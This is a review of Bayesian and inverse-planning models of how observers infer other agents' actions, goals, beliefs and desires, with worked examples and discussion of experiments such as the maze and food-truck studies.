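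Results differed for point-light displays, which reduce an actor to twelve moving dots. The seven participants who had legs but not typical arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions, compared with 14 and 17 in the control group. They had no difficulty with the same arm actions in ordinary video. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise familiar actions by matching what they see to stored descriptions, and that motor simulation helps when the view is poor.

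The evidence that simulation is unnecessary for familiar actions is stronger than the evidence that it helps with difficult ones. The eight participants' disadvantage on point-light arm actions alone was statistically significant (p = .03), but the Bayes factor was only 1.6, which is weak support for a difference. Vannuscorps and Caramazza also acknowledge that people born without arms may have compensated by developing unusually good visual recognition. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* draws a similar conclusion from people born with facial paralysis, and raises the same possibility of compensation.

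These findings are evidence against the claim that recognition requires motor simulation, but not against Bayesian recognition. Bayesian updating requires a prediction for each candidate action, and the result is the same whether that prediction comes from a motor command or from a memory of watching other people reach.

### When the observer's models don't fit

Dindo and Chella assume that the observer's own models can adequately explain the movement. If they can't, the observer may still become confident in one of the actions it knows, because the update divides all the probability among them. Suppose the agent reaches past both bricks for a cup and the hand is at 30 cm after the first step. The prediction for blue is wrong by 16 cm, eight times the standard deviation of the noise, but the prediction for red is wrong by 20 cm. The observer therefore gives blue a probability above 0.9999999.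 Adding new particles doesn't help, since they come from the same repertoire. The observer needs a way to represent that the agent is doing something else, such as an extra hypothesis that makes only vague predictions.

The observer can make the same kind of mistake when the agent's body is unlike its own. Suppose the agent moves more slowly than the observer, covering only a quarter of the remaining distance in each step. On the way to the blue brick, its hand reaches 10 cm and then 13 cm, close to where the observer would expect it in a reach for red. If these observations contained no noise, the observer would give red a probability of 0.993. The evidence would only start to favour blue at the fifth step, when the hand was 4 cm past the red brick, and a particle filter might have no blue particles left by then.

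Wolpert and colleagues expect recognition to be harder the more the observer's motor system differs from the agent's. They suggest that people could learn additional models of how particular others differ from themselves.

Occlusion leaves the observer with predictions but nothing to compare them with. If the agent's hand disappears behind a box after the first step, the probability of red stays at 0.731 as long as the hand is equally likely to be hidden under either reach. The observer can keep predicting where the hand should be, but with less certainty over time. If the hand is hidden for the whole action, the observer can only use the traces the action leaves behind.

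### Reconstructing actions from their traces

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) studied what people can infer about an agent they never saw. They showed participants a 7-by-7 grid representing a room, with three possible goals in the corners, up to three doors, sometimes walls, and a pile of cookie crumbs the agent had dropped. Participants had to work out where the agent was going and, if there were several doors, which one it had used.

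The model reconstructs the paths the agent could have taken. In the notation used here, with O for the observed room and its crumbs,

P(door, goal|O) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(O|path) × P(path|door, goal)

where the sum runs over all possible paths. P(path|door, goal) is higher for efficient routes. P(O|path) assumes that the agent was equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere on its path, so it is one divided by the length of the path if the crumbs lie on it, and zero otherwise.

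For example, suppose there is one door and two equally likely goals, each with one efficient path that passes through the crumbs. If the path to goal A is 5 squares long and the path to goal B is 10, the likelihoods are 1/5 and 1/10, and goal A has a probability of two thirds. If A also has an equally short path that avoids the crumbs, and the agent chooses between the two paths to A at random, the likelihood for A falls to 1/10 and the goals are equally probable.

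In the first experiment, 40 participants rated the possible doors and goals in 23 rooms. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.94. In a follow-up with 160 participants, marks in each room showed which doors or goals the agent had chosen on nine earlier visits. The model set its priors from these marks, and the correlation was 0.91.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues also tested whether participants could have relied on simple visual cues, such as which goal was closest to the crumbs. They trained a statistical model to predict participants' goal judgements from the distances between the crumbs, goals and doors and from the number of doors. For rooms left out of its training, the model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at only 0.49. But it was trained to predict only which goal participants rated highest in each room, not how sure they were, which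 put it at a disadvantage in predicting graded ratings. The result rules out one set of cues, but a different cue-based model might predict the judgements more accurately.

In a more direct test, another 40 participants drew the path they thought the agent had taken. The proportions of paths using each door and goal correlated at 0.89 with the ratings in the first experiment. Lopez-Brau and colleagues infer that people sample paths according to their probability. But each participant drew only one path per room, so the same proportions could arise if each person were sure of one path but people differed on which.

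The model fit less well when 40 participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two agents had been in the room. Its correlation with their judgments across 15 rooms was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91), compared with 0.19 for the cue-based model. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that this task is harder because people have to compare reconstructions involving one agent with those involving two.

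All these tasks gave participants a lot of help. The instructions in the first experiment said that the agent walked directly to one of the three goals, and participants always knew that somebody had been there. In everyday life, an observer also has to know which traces an action leaves. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite field research in which vervet monkeys failed to infer from a python's tracks that it was nearby, even after seeing pythons make such tracks.

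An observer who knows which traces to expect can also learn from their absence. Lifting an upside-down cup of rice would probably spill some grains, so a clean table is evidence that nobody lifted it. If the cup holds a few large stones instead, a clean table provides little evidence, because somebody could lift the cup and put it back without leaving a trace. *What happened here?* presents evidence that children can use a lack of traces to infer what somebody did.

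Different actions sometimes leave the same trace. In one of the rooms, the crumbs show which goal the agent was pursuing but not which of two doors it came through. When two possible events make the crumbs equally likely, the crumbs leave the observer's prior odds between them unchanged, so the observer needs another trace to tell them apart. For example, a red brick missing from the pile doesn't show whether the agent stacked it or put it in a pocket, but looking at the tower might.

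## Inferring the intention behind an action

An observer who has recognised that the agent is picking up a red brick may still not know why. The agent could be building an all-red tower, taking its turn on a tower of alternating colours, or clearing the red bricks away to reach the blue ones. Conversely, an agent that wants a red brick could reach for one, ask its partner to pass one, or open a box. Because actions and intentions don't correspond one to one, the observer can't simply look up the intention behind each action.

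This many-to-one mapping is a difficulty for theories in which an observer understands an action by reproducing it. Csibra (2007), in *Action Mirroring and Action Understanding*, says that such mirroring requires the brain to translate the sight of an action into the motor program for a similar one. Even a perfect translation would give the observer only a program for grasping a red brick, which could be the same for all three builders. Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, argue that motor simulation is not sufficient for mindreading.

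Infants seem to use the context as well as the movement. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), infants watched an adult push a button with her head. When her hands had been busy holding a towel, the infants pushed the button with their own hands, but when her hands had been free, they used their heads. The adult's movement was the same each time, but the infants apparently thought she just wanted to push the button when her hands were busy, and wanted to push it *with her head* when they were free.

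If observers associate each action with several intentions, as a defender of mirroring could say, mirroring still doesn't explain how they select the most likely one in the present context. The defender could instead count the context as part of the action, so that pushing a button while your hands are full and pushing it while they are free are different actions. The observer then has to work out which parts of the context matter (the towel, but not its colour), which may be just as hard.

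### Inverse planning

In the tower example, the probability that an agent with a given intention would take red, P(A|I), was assumed. Inverse planning calculates this probability from how good each action would be for an agent with that intention. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sets out the method for an agent moving through a maze. The paper describes the maze as a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the effects and costs of those actions.

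The calculation has four steps:

1. For each goal g and each available action a, compute the value Q(a, g). This is minus the expected cost of reaching g if the agent takes a now and continues as cheaply as possible.
2. Turn the values into choice probabilities, with P(a|g) proportional to exp(βQ(a, g)). The probabilities for each goal must sum to one over the available actions.
3. Repeat this from each position the agent passes through, and multiply the probabilities of the actions it actually took. The product is the likelihood of the path given g.
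4. Multiply the likelihood by the prior P(g), and divide by the sum of these products over all the goals.

The parameter β sets how rational the observer takes the agent to be. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random and its actions provide no evidence about its goal. As β increases, the probability that the agent chooses the best action rises toward 1.

Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with a pile of red bricks ten steps to the left and a pile of blue ones ten steps to the right. Each step has a reward of −1, and the observer considers the two goals equally likely. If the agent wants red, a step to the left leaves nine more to take, so its value is −10. A step to the right leaves eleven, so its value is −12. Adding 11 to both values doesn't change the choice probabilities, so we can write the values as +1 and −1. If the agent wants blue, the two values are swapped.

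The agent now takes one step to the left. With β = 1, the probability of this step is e/(e + e⁻¹) = 0.881 if the agent wants red and 0.119 if it wants blue. Since the goals were equally likely before the step, red now has a probability of 0.881. An observer who starts from the same prior but assumes the agent is less rational, with β = 0.2, gives red a probability of only 0.599 after the same step.

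Observing more steps can make up for a low β. Each step to the left multiplies the odds of red against blue by exp(2β), which is 7.39 at β = 1 and 1.49 at β = 0.2. Five steps at β = 0.2 therefore provide as much evidence as one step at β = 1. Each step to the right cancels one to the left, so three steps left and one step right provide the same evidence about these two goals as two steps left.

An observer who doesn't know β can infer it along with the goal. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, two steps to the left give red a probability of 0.866. They also raise the probability that β is 1 from 0.5 to 0.603, because an agent that acts more randomly is less likely to keep going in one direction. But the observer can't measure β independently of the costs, since doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

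The division in the second step matters because an action is evidence only in comparison with what the agent could have done instead. If an agent walks round a solid wall, it had no other way past, so the detour has a probability of 1 whichever goal the agent has, and the observer learns nothing about its goal. If the wall has a gap that would save four steps on the way to B but none on the way to A, then at β = 0.5 an agent heading for A goes round with probability 0.5, and one heading for B with probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the detour raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.81.

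### Three experiments with mazes

People make inferences of this kind. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 adults watched a small circle, described in the instructions as an intelligent alien, move through a 17-by-9 grid. The grid contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Early in the path, they gave B a lower rating if the circle went round a wall with a gap than if it went round a solid one.

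The researchers compared four accounts of how participants inferred the agent's goals. In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it gets there, so any detour has to be noise. In the switching model, the agent may change its goal after any step. In the subgoal model, the agent may intend to visit another place on the way. The fourth account is a simple rule that the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards, regardless of the rest of the path.

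The second experiment used the same mazes with 16 new participants, who saw a longer path and then judged what the agent had intended at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four paths to a single visible goal and predicted whether, from a new starting point, the agent would take a direct route or one through a possible subgoal. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average judgements, estimated by a method that corrects for overfitting.

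| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did nearly as well as the switching model. On most paths the agent's latest movement pointed to the same goal as its whole history, so a high correlation is weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from a small group of trials in which the agent had passed a wall with a gap and its last few steps fitted goals A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the agent had earlier gone round the wall. The simple rule gave the two goals almost equal ratings because it did not use that part of the path.

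The third experiment shows how observers can avoid inferring a subgoal from every bend in a path. A subgoal always makes a detour more probable, but a plan with a subgoal has a lower prior probability than one without. As the subgoal model predicted, participants favoured the indirect route when the detours were long and passed through the same place from different starting points. A small deviation could be noise, and an obstacle can explain a detour without a subgoal.

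No single model matched participants best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants also inferred which *kind* of goal the agents had. They found that, in each experiment, the model that best matched participants also made the agents' paths most probable. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

They also fitted β afterwards. The best value was 2 for the switching model in the first experiment, 0.5 for the same model in the second, and 5 for the subgoal model in the third. Participants in the second experiment had read that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led them to expect more erratic behaviour. The fits were good over a range of β values. But we can't learn from these fits how rational people assume an agent is before they see it move.

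### Bad plans and failed attempts

The choice rule with β allows for only one kind of mistake, because it treats each step in the wrong direction as a separate slip. In the corridor with β = 1, an agent who wanted blue would take ten steps to the left with a probability of 0.119¹⁰, or about six in ten billion. People who leave home without their keys and walk to the bus stop have made one mistake in planning, not a hundred separate slips, and then carried out the plan correctly.

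*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the planning itself. The agent searches for a route but examines only a limited number of states, and this limit varies at random from one search to the next. It then follows the partial plan and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Such an agent may use its only key on the nearest door and find too late that it needed the key elsewhere.

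Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers the agent's goal using a particle filter like the one for recognising reaches, except that each particle contains a goal and a partial plan. The filter extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so the observer doesn't need to work out the best route to every goal in advance. The method can also bring back goals that the filter has dropped, by proposing goals close to the agent's current position and plans that branch off where an old plan stopped matching the agent's behaviour.

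Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent must collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. Eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the method's and at 0.51 with those of a baseline that used the β rule. On one path the agent had to turn back for a second key, which showed that it wanted the blue gem. The baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because under the β rule an agent can quite easily undo its own steps by chance.

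The researchers also measured how often the method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path. In the gem game it did so in 74% of cases, compared with 33% for the baseline, which is no better than guessing. The method took 0.86 seconds per step on average, and the baseline took 154 seconds. The baseline did badly because it couldn't finish calculating the values of all the states in the time allowed. A version of the baseline that knew in advance which states the agent would visit reached 80%. In a much smaller taxi problem with 125 states, the ordinary baseline finished its calculations and was right 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the new method.

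Many of the test paths came from the same planning model that the method assumes, which gives the method an advantage. But when five people played the games instead, the method still ranked their true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem game and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. The comparison with human judgements needs more caution because it comes from a pilot study of eight people.

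*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports larger experiments and adds two more kinds of mistake. The agent can confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it didn't plan. In the block game, for example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" stacks "paer". Observers recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The β model gave "reap" a higher probability, because the agent could reach that word from "paer" in fewer moves.

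In the gem game, an agent used its key on the first of two doors and could then no longer reach the red gem. Observers still concluded that it wanted the red gem, whereas the β model's estimate shifted towards the yellow one, which the agent could reach without a key. The model that allowed for several kinds of mistake fitted people's judgements best overall in both games, but not for every kind of mistake. When the agent only took a few false steps in the gem game, models without limited planning did slightly better. In the block game, the β model also fitted well when the agent planned badly, perhaps because the agent corrected those mistakes within a move or two. Alanqary and colleagues assume that agent and observer share the same model of the environment, so their model can't attribute an odd route to a false belief about where the keys are.

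Even toddlers can work out what somebody was trying to do from failed attempts. In an experiment by Meltzoff (1995), an adult tried three times to pull apart a toy dumbbell, and each time a hand slipped off. The 18-month-olds who watched these attempts pulled the toy apart about as often as those who saw the adult succeed. Those who saw the adult handle the toy in other ways, or not handle it at all, seldom pulled it apart. In a follow-up study, children copied the act after one successful demonstration but not after one failed attempt.

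Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, propose a simpler way to pick the intended goal, which needs neither β nor a model of how planning goes wrong. For each possible goal, the observer divides the length of the best route from the start by the length of the route the agent has taken plus the shortest way to finish it:

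r(g) = shortest distance from start to g / (distance covered + shortest distance still to go)

The goal with the highest ratio is the one for which the agent has wasted the least effort. Suppose an agent carries a brick six squares to the right and drops it. Goal A is four squares further on, and goal B is closer to the brick, two squares back and one to the side. But the ratio is 10/(6 + 4) = 1 for A and only 5/(6 + 3) = 0.56 for B, because an agent who wanted B would have overshot it.

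Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka tested this rule on data from a computer experiment in which people manipulated two-dimensional objects. They report that it predicted the intended goals with high accuracy and did significantly better than choosing the nearest goal or the one most likely beforehand. The ratio is not a probability, though, so an observer can't use it to judge how much to trust the answer or when a strong prior should outweigh it.

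They also suggest a way to decide whether the agent has any goal at all, which was assumed in the maze experiments. The observer calculates the proportion of steps that take the agent further from where it started. A direct walk scores 1, and aimless wandering scores less. But a purposeful errand can also score less than 1. Somebody who walks five steps to fetch a brick and five steps back scores 0.5, unless the observer treats the trip as two separate actions. The measure also leaves out actions that don't aim at a final state, such as waving goodbye.

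### Reading the intention from a grasp

All these methods infer the intention from the agent's choices. Researchers who study movement approach the many-to-one problem differently, suggesting that actions that look the same may differ slightly. If people grasp a brick differently when they plan to stack it than when they plan to throw it, the grasp provides some evidence of what they will do next.

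To test this, experimenters keep the object and surroundings the same and change only what the person intends to do. *The visible face of intention*, a 2014 review of this research, traces the method to a study in which people picked up a disk and either fitted it carefully into place or threw it. Their hands spent longer slowing down on the way to the disk when they were going to fit it into place.

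In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo and colleagues filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. They measured 16 features of each movement at ten points between the start of the reach and the grasp. The features differed reliably between drinking and pouring, and the difference changed during the movement. The reach therefore contains information about the person's intention before they lift the bottle, but these measurements don't show whether an observer can use it.

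In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), 20 observers judged whether each grasp was made to drink or to pour. They were right for 74% of the drinking grasps and 73% of the pouring grasps, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A statistical model that used only features of the movement predicted about the same accuracy, which suggests that the observers were picking up those features.

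Other results are less encouraging. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) points out that the observers in Cavallo and colleagues' study could not predict the intention when tested on the whole set of movements. It also notes that most studies show a close-up of an arm and an object from the side. It found that adults did not distinguish the intentions in more naturalistic scenes. People also differ in how they move, and *Doing It Your Way* (2016) found that some individual styles are harder to read than others.

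Even the favourable result provides limited evidence about any one grasp. With accuracies of 74% and 73%, an observer is about 2.7 times as likely to judge that a grasp is for drinking when the person is going to drink as when the person is going to pour. If the two intentions were equally likely beforehand, this judgement raises the probability of drinking from 0.5 to 0.73. On average, an observer's judgement provides about a sixth of the one bit needed to determine the intention.

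Context can easily outweigh the evidence from a grasp. If an empty glass and a waiting guest make pouring nine times as likely as drinking, a grasp that looks like drinking only lowers the probability of pouring from 0.90 to 0.77. The observers in these experiments also had only two intentions to choose between. Outside the laboratory, somebody may grasp a bottle to move it, read the label or hand it to a friend, and the ability to tell drinking from pouring may be of little help in distinguishing these intentions.

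Small differences in movement therefore reduce the many-to-one problem but don't solve it. They are most useful when the context leaves two intentions about equally likely and the observer can see the hand clearly.

### Planning and motor accounts

Rational-planning and motor accounts disagree partly because they address different steps between intention and movement. Dindo and colleagues describe the two as having complementary strengths. Planning accounts deal with goals, beliefs and desires but leave out most of the detail of movement. Motor accounts include that detail but rarely extend to beliefs and desires. Planning accounts also apply to agents whose bodies are unlike the observer's, but they require finding a rational plan for each goal. Motor accounts avoid this by using the observer's own movement models in place of the agent's, which introduces the observer's biases.

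The evidence fits this division fairly well. Models of arm and hand movement can't easily explain the maze results, because the agents were circles on a grid and the inference depended on the route they had passed up. Nor can such models easily explain "paer" or the infants' use of the towel. However, a planning model at the scale of whole actions can't distinguish a grasp for drinking from one for pouring, because both start with the same reach for the bottle. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know how hands move, but the results from people born without typical upper limbs show that this knowledge need not come from the observer's own motor system.

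The distinction between the accounts also depends on how finely the model describes an action. If the planner takes into account the effort of turning the wrist, the best grasp may differ for pouring and drinking, and inverse planning could then explain the difference that movement researchers measure. Baker and colleagues note that the mathematics of Markov decision problems extends to motor action, though their own experiments cover only routes through mazes.

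Baker and colleagues also point out that inverse planning doesn't settle whether people understand others by applying a theory or by simulating them. An observer could obtain the values Q(a, g) from general knowledge about how agents behave, or by working out what they themselves would do to reach g, and the resulting calculation can be identical. To distinguish the two, they propose measuring how observers themselves plan in a given situation, then testing whether those plans, run in reverse, predict how the same observers interpret another agent's actions. If simulation is right, an observer who habitually takes the long way round a wall should see nothing odd in an agent that does the same.

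## Inferring beliefs together with desires

The agents in the maze experiments knew where the goals and walls were, so a surprising route had to come from a surprising goal or a slip. If an agent can be mistaken about either, a false belief can explain the route just as well. The observer therefore has to infer beliefs and desires together, as Dennett argued.

Suppose a kitchen drawer contained biscuits and an apple, and somebody has moved the apple to the fridge. The agent wants the apple with probability 0.8 and the biscuits with probability 0.2. It knows the biscuits are in the drawer, and it goes to where it thinks the food it wants is. It was in the kitchen during the move, so the probability that it still thinks the apple is in the drawer is 0.1. The agent then opens the drawer.

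An agent who wants biscuits always does this, which contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An agent who wants the apple does it only if it is mistaken, which contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that the agent wants biscuits is therefore 0.2/0.28 = 0.714.

If the agent was out of the room during the move, the probability that it is mistaken might be 0.9. The apple then contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that the agent wants the apple is 0.72/0.92 = 0.783. The action and the prior over desires are the same as before, but the observer reaches the opposite conclusion because the agent did not see the move. The two explanations are equally probable when the probability of the mistake is 0.25.

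| What the agent wants and thinks | Present during the move | Absent during the move |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the apple, thinks it is in the drawer | 0.286 | 0.783 |
| Wants the apple, knows it is in the fridge | 0 | 0 |
| Wants biscuits, thinks the apple is in the drawer | 0.071 | 0.196 |
| Wants biscuits, knows the apple is in the fridge | 0.643 | 0.022 |

The observer needs the probabilities of these combinations, not just the totals for each desire and each belief. If the agent was present, it wants the apple with probability 0.286 and knows where the apple is with probability 0.643. Multiplying the two would give a probability of 0.184 that the agent wants the apple and knows it is in the fridge, but such an agent would not have opened the drawer. Learning what the agent wants also changes the estimate of what it believes. The probability that the agent is mistaken is 0.357 after it opens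 the drawer, but rises to 1 if it says it wants the apple and falls back to 0.1 if it says it wants biscuits.

An observer can also infer whether the agent was present. If presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, seeing the agent open the drawer raises the probability that it was absent to 0.767. The agent's next action may remove the remaining uncertainty. If it shuts the drawer without taking anything and goes to the fridge, only the first row of the table fits.

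An observer who assumes that the agent knows where everything is will conclude that it certainly wants biscuits. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a general form of this mistake, in which a system learns a person's goals from choices based on false beliefs. Under one standard model of choice, the system learns goals that would make the mistaken behaviour sensible in the real world.

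A strong belief and a weak desire can also lead to the same action as a weak belief and a strong desire. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If the walk takes 10 units of effort, he should go whenever the book's value to him, multiplied by the probability he gives to the library being open, exceeds 10. A probability of 0.9 and a value of 12 would be enough, and so would a probability of 0.1 and a value of 110. Context can favour other explanations. If Harold is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the returns box.

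### Planning with incomplete information

To run this inference on longer sequences of actions, the observer needs a model of how an agent plans when it can't see everything. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the Markov decision problems of the maze experiments to such agents. It adds the probability of each observation the agent could make in each state. The agent has a probability b(s) for every state s. After taking action a and observing o, it updates these probabilities to

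b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′, a) × Σ P(s′|s, a) × b(s)

where the sum runs over the previous states. The agent chooses its next action using these probabilities, since it doesn't know the true state.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate this with a standard game. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening for a growl. When the agent listens, it correctly hears which side the growl comes from 85% of the time. After it hears one growl from the left, opening the right door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is better. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.97, and the expected value of opening the right door to 6.7.

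An observer who can't hear the growls can still infer from the agent opening the right-hand door that it probably heard them on the left. But if the observer knows there was only one growl, and the agent opens the door on its last move, there are two possible explanations. The agent may mind the tiger less than expected (an encounter worth −63 or better would justify the risk), or it may overrate its hearing, believing it is right more than 90% of the time. The observer can't tell which from the action alone.

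Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model, which they call Bayesian theory of mind, treats the agent as a POMDP planner and runs the planning in reverse. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write out the inference for a single action. With V for what the agent sees, S for the state of the world, D for its desires, and B₀ and B₁ for its beliefs before and after it looks, the posterior is

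P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S|A) ∝ P(A|B₁, D) × P(B₁|V, B₀) × P(V|S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The rightmost term is the observer's prior over the agent's initial beliefs, its desires and the world. P(V|S) is the probability of what the agent sees, given where it stands and what blocks its view. P(B₁|V, B₀) describes how seeing this changes its beliefs. P(A|B₁, D) is the choice rule with β from inverse planning, applied to the world as the agent believes it to be. Pezzulo's chain begins with the agent's beliefs, so it has no counterpart to V. In the kitchen example, V distinguishes an agent who watched the move from one who was absent.

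### The food-truck experiments

Both papers test the model with a story about a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit a campus with two parking spots. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, even though that truck never appears.

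Participants watched animations of this kind, with the student's field of view marked. They rated from 1 to 7 how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at first that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The 78 scenarios differed in the buildings, the starting point, the route and whether one or two trucks were present.

In 2011, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student always knows the trucks' locations, and 0.61 and 0.39 for one in which his beliefs never change. These figures cover the 54 scenarios in which he finished his walk. The researchers dropped the other 24, which stopped midway, after participants said they found them confusing.

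The first experiment in the 2017 paper included the unfinished walks but left out five scenarios in which the student's route made no sense under the model. It also compared the model with two new alternatives. In one, the student doesn't mind how far they walk, so a long detour is no evidence of a strong desire. The other predicts the ratings directly from cues such as movement towards a truck, without representing the student's mind.

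In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw the agent's path but not the food carts, and had to infer which cart was in each of three places. They knew that the agent liked cart A best and cart C least, and that A or B might be closed. On one path, the agent looks into the north hall, then the west hall, and returns north to eat. Participants judged that B was in the north, A was in the west and presumably closed, and C was in the east, which matched the model's inference.

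| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The table gives correlations with people's average ratings in the 2017 paper, again corrected for overfitting. The cue model predicts belief ratings as well as the full model does, so these ratings alone don't show that people reason backwards from a plan. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue model's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each. The model also had five weights fitted to the belief ratings, and it did worst on desires. The second experiment is harder to explain with cues, since the cue model did much worse than the full model even with 48 fitted weights. But participants in that experiment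 knew the agent's preferences and judged only where the carts were, so it didn't test whether they could infer a belief and a desire at once.

The evidence for joint inference therefore comes mainly from the first experiment. The two papers probably report the same data, since both describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants (six women and eleven men), one of whom was excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. If the data are the same, the similar results are not a replication.

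The ratings also can't show how people arrive at their answers. Baker and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other. An observer could reach such conclusions without weighing every combination of beliefs and desires, for example by estimating the student's desires from his whole route and then using them to work out what he believed at the start.

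### Why belief judgements fit less well

In 2011, Baker and colleagues suggested that beliefs are harder to infer from actions than desires are. Reaching for a glass shows what a person wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. They note that infants can infer goals by about five months, while reasoning about false beliefs appears in rudimentary form at about eighteen months and becomes robust only around age four.

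The scenarios in the 2017 analysis fall into seven types, such as those where the student walks straight to the near truck and those where the student checks the far spot and turns back. Participants' desire ratings differed between types but hardly at all within them, so a model could score well on desires by getting seven patterns right. Belief ratings also depended on the details of each scene, including how far the student had to walk to see the far spot. The model predicted this difference, with about three times as much variance within types for beliefs as for desires.

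Averaging the scenarios within each type raised the model's correlation with belief ratings from 0.78 to 0.91, and with desire ratings from 0.91 to 0.97. Within types, its predictions had a partial correlation of 0.28 with belief ratings and 0.07 with desire ratings, the second of which is indistinguishable from zero. The model therefore did better than chance at predicting how belief ratings differed between scenarios of the same type, while desire ratings contained few such differences to predict. For this reason, its lower overall correlation for beliefs doesn't mean that it captures less about them.

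These explanations are compatible, but neither paper tests them against each other. The difference between the questions may also have mattered. The belief question asked what the student had thought before he set off, whereas his desires stayed the same throughout the walk.

### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

In the five scenarios that the 2017 paper left out, the student took the longer way round a building. No combination of beliefs and desires made this route sensible, and these scenarios accounted for most of the model's largest errors in the 2011 paper. People also make systematic mistakes of this kind, which the β rule would treat as random slips.

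*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models hyperbolic discounting along with false beliefs. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes it takes the $100 instead.

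Evans and colleagues distinguish agents who foresee their own temptation from agents who don't. Alice, whom they call Naive, prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop when both are some way off. She takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation when she reaches the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

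Their model infers the agent's desires and beliefs together with its impatience, its type and how randomly it acts. From Alice's route, it infers either that she acts very randomly or that she is Naive and values the café somewhat more than doughnuts. If she valued the café much more, she would have walked past the doughnut shop. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The observer can learn how much she likes noodles only by assuming she thought the shop was open, because liking noodles would not affect her route if she knew it was closed.

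Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it choose the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For each route, the model and the participants agreed on which of four kinds of explanation was least likely.

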